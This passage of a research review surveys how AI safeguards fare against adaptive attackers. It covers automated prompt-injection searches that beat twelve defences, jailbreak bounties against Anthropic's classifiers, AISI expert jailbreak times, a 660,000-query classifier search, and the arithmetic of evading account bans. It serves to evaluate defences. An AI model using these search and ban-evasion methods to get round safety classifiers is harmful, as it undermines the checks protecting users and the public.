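Three of the twelve defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, like the safety classifiers around commercial chatbots. The remaining two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret task and treats failure at it as a sign of tampering, while MELON runs the assistant a second time under a different instruction and checks whether it takes the same actions.

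| Defence | Kind | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
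| Data Sentinel | Secret task | over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | 95% |

The figures for the filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figure is for Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmarks differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences, and Nasr and colleagues did not intend it as a ranking.

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The direct evidence about jailbreaks therefore comes from just two defences, though both failed almost completely. Circuit Breakers is the technique behind RR, which had held Scale AI's testers to a 51.7% success rate. A year later, an automated attack broke Circuit Breakers every time on the same list of harmful requests.

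### How the attacks searched

All the automated attacks repeat the same cycle. A program proposes some text, scores the response, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues used three versions of this cycle. One follows gradients, like the 2023 suffix search, and they found it the least reliable. Another uses reinforcement learning to adjust the attacker, a language model without safety training, towards whatever earns a higher score. The attacker made five attempts per session over 32 sessions, or 160 attempts for each request, and received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

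The third version is an evolutionary search. A language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the best go into the next round. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually stopped after 100 to 200. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Many hobbyists could send that many queries, at least where the service did not cut them off.

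The attacking model got high scores against StruQ by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What the defences added

A defence can fail 99% of the time because it is useless or because the model it protects is weak. Finding out which requires testing the same model without the defence. The evolutionary search beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, so Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching added almost no protection. PIGuard added more, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

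The search succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, which is plausible but untested. The choice of model affected the outcome more than most of the defences did.

The benchmark's ready-made attack could not have revealed any of this. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who added any of the seven defences tested on that model could have reported zero attack success and credited the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting. On MetaSecAlign, which had already been trained against prompt injection, the rate was 5% without Spotlighting and 1% with it.

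Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, so that planted instructions cannot change which steps it takes. Against these designs, the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios, so the failure of twelve defences does not show that every possible defence fails. Such designs suit only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do. They also offer little protection against a jailbreak, because the user's harmful instruction is itself the plan.

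### A contest with 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges, which covered a range of models and defences. Contestants typed text into a web page, watched the assistant reason and act on it, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. Nobody told them which defences, if any, were running.

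Most submissions failed. With MELON protecting GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, 1.1% of submissions succeeded, compared with 2.3% without it. A low success rate per submission is weak evidence that a defence works, because a contestant needed only one success. In several challenges the success rate was higher with the defence than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without. Different people may have attempted the two versions, so this does not prove that Spotlighting did harm, but it gives no sign of any benefit.

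Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, the contestants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Much of the contestants' advantage came from how many of them there were. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Several hundred people who each start from a different idea are together a much stronger attacker than any one of them. Most criminals cannot call on such a crowd, but they can copy an attack that someone in one has found and published.

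### Fifteen rounds with a memory

Scale AI's testers and the contestants learned from their failures, but neither experiment isolated the effect of learning. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) isolated it with a benchmark in which one language model attacks another. In one of its 21 scenarios, the defending model is a coding assistant with an earlier user's password in its context. In another, the defending model decides whether to accept a scientific paper. Most of the scenarios concern prompt injection or leaked information rather than dangerous knowledge. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender starts each round afresh, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

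| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from 945 contests, with each of the three models playing both sides. In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues had given slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, when the researchers stopped the experiment to save computing costs.

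The columns differ partly because of how the benchmark was designed. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios until attacks could succeed over several rounds, so scenarios where attacks succeeded immediately or never were less likely to remain unchanged. The benchmark is good evidence that a single-round test can miss weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in general.

A smaller experiment tested whether memory helps an attacker. Across three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that memory won none. Both had 15 attempts, so the gain in this experiment came from using one failure to plan the next attempt rather than from retrying alone.

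The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. An attacking model may refuse to write an attack, and the defender then wins because of the attacker's safety training. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost.

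Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the averages did not show. In follow-up tests with Opus as the attacker, Opus as defender leaked the password in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini in 12. Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 47 of 60 and Opus in none. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later text that contradicted its original material. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Wrongful acceptances of the paper stopped, but the password leaked as often as before, so an attacker free to choose a target would go for the password.

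The defending models had no real tools, and the secrets were invented. A program determined success by searching the output for particular text or decisions. A broader rule that also counted protected text inside a refusal raised the number of successes from 108 to 152.

### Cisco's test of commercial models

The largest comparison of commercial models by this method comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 conversational attacks. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and conversational attacks 7.89% to 88.30%.

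Many models that looked strong on single prompts did worse in conversation. The failure rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88.30% of the time in conversation with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money or time may not realise that this affects safety.

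Three Amazon models went the other way, with attacks succeeding less often in conversation than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%, the lowest figure of all. If only the number of turns differed, attackers should do at least as well in conversation, because they can stop after the first message. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the requests they contained. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal, and the gap for a given model does not isolate the effect of extra turns. Their rates are also per attack, with about 4.8 attacks to a conversation, so rates per conversation could differ.

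Cisco tested the models without the filters and system prompts used in finished products, and its researchers chose many of the test prompts because they were hard for models to refuse. The results therefore measure how well the models' refusal training holds up against difficult prompts, not how often ChatGPT or Claude complies with harmful requests from its users.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It added that attacks on 15 models had succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. That range matches the one in Cisco's May report, which covered every kind of harmful request, from profanity to murder, so it is almost certainly not a success rate for questions about biological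 weapons. The article also did not indicate whether the information would have helped anyone build a biological weapon.

Cisco has a commercial interest in its researchers' conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the findings were meant to inform AI Defense, a Cisco product. This does not make the measurements wrong, and they broadly agree with what Scale AI and Jain and colleagues found. But protection outside the model includes filters, and Nasr and colleagues had beaten four of those. Although Cisco's tests show that models need additional protection, they do not show that the products on sale provide enough.

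### Should the strongest attacker set the standard?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest attacker, one who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued similarly that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Designs leak, and users can't tell whether they already have. All the defences in the study were public except Google's Model Armor, which was proprietary and still failed 90% of the time.

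The same reasoning applies to computing power. Modern ciphers are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that can be broken in a few days on rented processors lacks that security, since many attackers can afford the rental and the price keeps falling. Nasr and colleagues therefore tested only whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required.

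Critics can fairly object that laboratory attacks differ from real crimes in the effort behind them. The attackers in these tests often knew the defence in advance. They received information that a real service would withhold, including the confidence score behind each filter's decision. They also retried without penalty, where a commercial provider could flag the requests or ban the account. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers held attackers to limits no real attacker obeyed, whereas the complaint here is that researchers gave them advantages few real attackers have. Real attackers also seem not to need elaborate methods. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes Cisco's threat intelligence team, which examined prompts that hackers had used and found no sophisticated techniques.

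Knowing the defence makes an attack more reliable, but keeping it secret gives only weak protection. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of it, compared with 95% when it had the full design. The contestants won every challenge without knowing which defences they faced. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) also report that an automated attack did considerably better than earlier ones against layered defences, without being adapted to those defences.

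Feedback and retries without penalty are harder to dismiss. When Jain and colleagues hid the earlier attempts and replies from their attacker, none of its attacks succeeded, so feedback can matter a great deal. None of these experiments measured how much flags or bans would have hindered an attacker. For prompt injection, a lack of feedback is a realistic handicap, because an attacker who plants text on a web page may never see what the victim's assistant did with it. Such an attacker could rehearse on a private copy of the same system. Jain and colleagues tested something similar by recording successful sequences of attacks and replaying them. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they came from, and in 11.8% against a different model. Rehearsal therefore works well only if the attacker can identify the target and get hold of a copy.

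The best reply to the objection is that a strong test measures something other than the risk of a crime. Write $s(a,d)$ for the success rate of attacker $a$ against defence $d$. A developer who calls a defence robust is making a claim about every attacker in some set $A$, and so about the worst case,

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a,d).$$

Each test uses one attacker from the set $A$, so the worst case across the set is at least as bad as the result. If a ready-made attack succeeds against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, the worst case is at least 2% and could be as high as 100%. If a stronger attack succeeds 96% of the time, nobody can claim that the defence stops more than 4% of attacks by the strongest attacker in $A$. Every test therefore sets an upper limit on the robustness a defence can claim, but the limit from a weak test is so high that it rules out little. No test can prove robustness; the most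 an evaluation can do, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Suppose, though, that the attackers a company actually faces form a smaller set $R$ within $A$, because they have no confidence scores and lose their accounts after 20 suspicious requests. The worst case over $R$ cannot exceed the worst case over $A$, and may be far below it. A company can legitimately claim protection against $R$ alone, but it must then define $R$ and test the restrictions it assumes, such as whether it can detect an attack within 20 requests and whether a banned user can open another account. None of the twelve defences came with such a claim. Most papers reported a low success rate for old attacks and left readers to infer that the defence was secure, an inference that Nasr and colleagues refuted.

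Nasr and colleagues still see some value in weak defences, and they recommend filters as one component among several. Filters are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be the majority. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. Stopping most attempts can be enough for a company that wants fewer offensive poems, but a company worried about a biological weapon has to consider the most capable person who might try.

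### A long conversation and a long campaign

Attackers can be persistent in several ways. Scale AI's testers kept trying within a conversation, where the model had access to everything said earlier. The automated attackers of Nasr and colleagues, and those of Jain and colleagues, made repeated fresh attempts, and only the attacker kept information from earlier ones. None of these experiments measured a third kind of persistence, in which someone spends weeks on one goal.

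The history of a conversation may help an attacker if the model has already complied with part of a request, but an earlier refusal can put the model on guard. Jain and colleagues tested the same attacker on three scenarios. It won 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round, 31.5% when the defender could see the whole exchange, and 14.8% with instructions written for a continuing conversation. Scale AI's testers also found that, against some defences, a single refusal could ruin the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again.

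They could start again without penalty, and so can an ordinary chatbot user. A memory that lasts only as long as the conversation protects against attackers who don't think to open a new one. To keep the benefit, a provider has to link a user's separate conversations, which is a task for monitoring rather than model training.

An attacker whose campaign lasts weeks can make more attempts, and also has time to learn the subject, recruit help, buy accounts and try other models. The operators of a 2025 espionage campaign kept working with one model for days. The provider also has time to adjust its classifiers, so a jailbreak found in the first week may be useless in the third. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke did not change in response to the attacks.

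How much a third move would help is unknown, but the replay experiment gives a rough idea of what an attacker would lose. Successful attacks worked again about two-thirds of the time on the same model and about an eighth of the time on another company's. After an update to the same model, the rate would presumably fall somewhere in between, so the attacker could reuse some attacks and would have to search again to replace the rest. Many of the searches took a few dozen queries, so the delay might be short unless the provider could also detect the search.

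## The public challenge to Anthropic's safety classifiers

Before Anthropic relied on safety classifiers to protect its models, it paid outsiders to try to break the classifiers. Invited testers found no universal jailbreak in a bounty program, but one team found one in a later challenge open to anyone.

### Written rules and streamed answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. The permitted categories are meant to stop the classifiers from blocking chemistry in general.

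A language model not trained to refuse then writes requests and replies for every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The rest of the training set is harmless requests written by contractors. When Anthropic learns of a new threat, it can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

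The first version had two classifiers. One read the request, and the other followed the reply while the user was already reading it, so it had to judge an unfinished text. After each token, this output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If $z_\tau$ is its raw score after token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, then the estimate after token $t$ is

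$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t}\,\sigma(z_\tau).$$

The system stops the reply as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. The formula takes the maximum because a reply cut off at token 50 stays cut off, even if the next 500 tokens would have been harmless. The classifier therefore has hundreds of chances to wrongly stop a long harmless reply.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. Anthropic set the prototype's threshold so low that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for any commercial service. A later version ran on a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but on a service with a million conversations a day it would mean 3,800 more refusals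 daily.

The later version of the classifiers cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Those prompts included attacks designed to get past classifiers, but they could not change in response to a refusal, so Anthropic needed human testers to get evidence about adaptive attackers.

### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, the testers tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the prototype, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single technique that worked on all ten would earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from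 usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated the estimate against testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report covered more than five questions, and no tester covered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total, because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

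One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The researchers reasonably did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading more than they defeated the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded. Presumably the testers had changed many questions so much to get them past the classifiers that no model would have given a dangerous answer. Trained refusal lowered the success rate to about 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided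 most of the protection on this sample.

The bounty's main limitation is that the testers attacked a system too strict for practical use. Sharma and colleagues later built a version covering the same subjects that refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and performed even better against the testers' prompts. But the testers had written those prompts for the earlier system and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

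### A week open to everyone

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's web page about the work, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out those who tried but didn't pass any level.

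Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the technique for some other questions. The other two passed using methods that did not count as universal. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. It eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

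The public challenge differed from the bounty in several ways, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a crowd had succeeded where selected testers failed. The challenge had fewer questions, all on a single subject, and its classifiers were presumably closer to the permissive later version than to the prototype. Its participants also got much better feedback, because a program graded their answers as they went along. Testers in the bounty usually submitted a report, learned which answers had passed, and got one more try.

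That grader helped the participants a great deal. Anthropic points out that a person who really wanted a chemical weapon could check an answer only by following its instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed any weakness it found.

Other features of the challenge made its attackers weaker than some real ones. They had seven days, and all the successes came in the last two, so a longer contest might well have produced more. The prizes were also small compared with what a government or a wealthy group could spend.

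### Classifiers that see both sides of the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the reply, so each could miss harm that was recognisable only from the two together. Attackers could exploit this, though doing so usually made the answers somewhat worse.

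Anthropic's researchers first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they then added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the protected model's own internal activity. If $a_t$ is the list of numbers that represents this activity at token $t$, the probe calculates

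$$\sigma(w\cdot a_t + b),$$

where $w$ gives each number a weight and $b$ is a constant, both learned from examples. The model has to produce the numbers anyway to write its reply, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model over the same token would take about 8 billion. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not condemn a whole reply.

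The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores, which works better than using either alone. On a collection of old jailbreaks, the probe's judgements differed more from the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' judgements differed from each other, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in further bounties. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

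| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which in this study meant one that got answers to all eight questions. They had found four against the two separate classifiers, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. These classifiers had the same basic design as the prototype that withstood the original bounty, but they refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. Much of the prototype's apparent strength may have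 come from refusing so much.

The savings in the table are large and well documented, but the evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the two separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that it is more robust than the plain exchange classifier is even weaker, since an equally vulnerable system would produce one or none nearly half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed over time.

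According to a footnote in the paper, the bounty also produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody succeeds may therefore only mean that the strongest attackers did not take part.

### How many hours an expert needs

Some of those stronger attackers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. Its staff pose as attackers and record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. According to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested.

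The time testers needed had risen sharply in one area, questions about biological misuse. They broke through one leading system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert work and a new technique. The institute attributes the increase to more safety training, faster repair of known jailbreaks, and extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's classifiers.

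How long a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the subject and the developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across developers, recent models took between 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were not much harder to break. In a competition that the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to how much developers spend on safeguards, which would also explain why biology, where they have spent most, is much better protected.

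In 2026 the institute also tested safeguards against cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that it took the institute six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds of testing on the next model, in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exploited. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected to find similar ones if they continued.

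OpenAI had meanwhile spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on its own automated search for jailbreaks. The best one let an attacker solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running, but none after the safeguards were repaired. Fixing a known attack evidently does not prevent an expert from finding another.

Davies has good reason to call time "a pretty rough metric". The institute's staff had spent two years improving their methods, so seven hours of their work in 2025 represented more skill than seven hours in 2023. They expect a novice would take far longer. They also had help that criminals lack. For GPT-5.6, they knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and saw each classifier's verdict immediately. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI had also switched off some enforcement so the institute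 could examine parts of the system separately. The hours are therefore best used to compare safeguards, not to estimate how long a criminal would need.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against four models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Across all subjects, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume that the attacker puts in little effort. FAR.AI adds that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An attacker who can choose between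 models will presumably start with Grok 4.5 if it is capable enough for the task.

OpenAI reports further progress with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that attacking models wrote the fixed test prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which makes the older models look worse than they would on fresh attacks. In another test, the attackers adapted during the conversation, and Astra passed only if it withstood all of a given number of attempts. This test represents a persistent attacker much better, and Astra again outperformed its predecessors.

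### 660,000 queries and the effect of bans

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. In a parallel test against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, the institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. It recommends that providers monitor many requests together, because they cannot detect a long search by judging each exchange separately.

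The low price is a little misleading, because the institute spent months developing the method and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. Still, queries cost only about a twentieth of a cent each, which would stop nobody. The practical obstacle is sending 660,000 of them before the provider intervenes. Even if the provider banned the attacker only once in every 1,000 queries, the search would use up about 660 accounts.

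A simpler example shows how bans work. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure gets the account banned with probability $b$. After every try there are three possibilities: the attacker has succeeded, the account is gone, or the attacker can try again. The third settles nothing, so the chance that an account produces a success before it is banned depends only on the other two:

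$$P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

With $p = 0.5\%$ and $b = 10\%$, $P$ is $0.005/(0.005+0.0995)$, or about 4.8%. An account that could never be banned would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. On average, the attacker needs $1/P$, or about 21, accounts, and each lasts fewer than ten tries. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker would need about 61 accounts.

Bans don't change the average number of tries, which is still 200. They add the price of the lost accounts, so their effect depends almost entirely on what a new account costs. Twenty-one accounts are a trivial expense at $1 each, but at $50 each they cost about $1,050, and some attackers would look for another model. If the provider checks identities so well that an attacker can open only three accounts, the chance of success falls to about 14%. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, whatever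 the reasons for them, suggest that accounts are not scarce.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of which favour the provider. It assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so $p$ stays the same on every account. In practice, an attacker uses what they learned on one account when they try the next, as the adaptive attackers of Jain and colleagues did from round to round. The calculation also assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, but $p$ may be zero for some requests.

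Other assumptions favour the attacker. New accounts start with a clean record, and the provider cannot link them to the old ones through a payment card or a pattern of behaviour. The provider never repairs its classifiers during the search, and one success is enough. If the attacker needed 30 separate answers and had to find a new jailbreak for each, the average number of accounts needed would rise from 21 to nearly 600. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak searches only once and can reuse it until the provider notices.

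A provider could also raise $b$. If half of all failures led to a ban, the attacker would need about 100 accounts. But classifiers flag innocent people too. Anthropic's 2026 system has a refusal rate of 0.05%. If all of those flags were mistakes and fell evenly on all users, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year would be flagged about once every two years. If each flag carried a 10% risk of a ban, nearly 5% of such users would lose their accounts every year. In reality the mistakes would fall mostly on chemists, biologists and others whose work resembles what the classifiers detect.

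Providers therefore have reason to look for a pattern before they ban anyone, which gives an attacker more tries per account than the example allows. They also have milder measures, such as Anthropic's switch to a weaker model on Claude Fable 5. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI gives it a closer automated review, sometimes has a person review it, and may restrict what the account can do before considering a ban. With Astra, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives its monitors more context on those users. In the example's terms, this lowers $p$ for suspicious users and lets anyone suspected by mistake keep their account.

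## Whether a jailbroken model is still useful to an attacker

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still give the attacker nothing useful, as many prompts from Anthropic's first bounty would have done. A jailbreak's severity therefore also depends on how much of its ability the model keeps while jailbroken and how much that ability adds to what the attacker could already do.

### Grading answers instead of counting refusals

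Early jailbreak studies often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one such result, a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a language with little training text. The original paper printed the beginning of a reply that looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues generated full replies, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent and of no use to a bomb-maker.

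They built a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with 313 requests that the major developers all forbid. A language model grades each reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The benchmark rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is specificity and $c$ is convincingness. A reply that agrees to help but gets 2 out of 5 for specificity and 1 out of 5 for convincingness scores $(0.25+0)/2$, or 0.125, whereas a check for refusal phrases would count it as a full success.

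Souly and colleagues compared the scores of several automated graders with those of five people, who rated 1,361 replies to requests made using 17 jailbreaks. On the scale from 0 to 1, the phrase check's scores averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, and StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 higher. The phrase check also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the jailbreaks it rated higher tended to be the ones people rated lower. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

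Most jailbreaks looked weak under the stricter grading. Only two of the 37 methods tried on GPT-4o averaged more than 0.5. When Souly and colleagues counted only the best-scoring method for each request, the average rose to 0.95. To match that, an attacker would have to recognise the best of dozens of replies to each request.

StrongREJECT can give a high score to a reply that is specific and convincing but wrong, which matters a great deal for dangerous work. Graders meant to measure harm also produce different scores for the same jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues scored a persuasion-based jailbreak at 52.7% with a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions, and at 6.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences.

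### Questions with known answers

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied the 37 methods to forbidden requests given to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* and measured it more directly. It is hard to check whether a model's bomb instructions would work, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They told some models not to discuss mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse those subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about bombs instead of apples. The strange wording might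 have confused the model, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form.

They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy without any restriction or jailbreak, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

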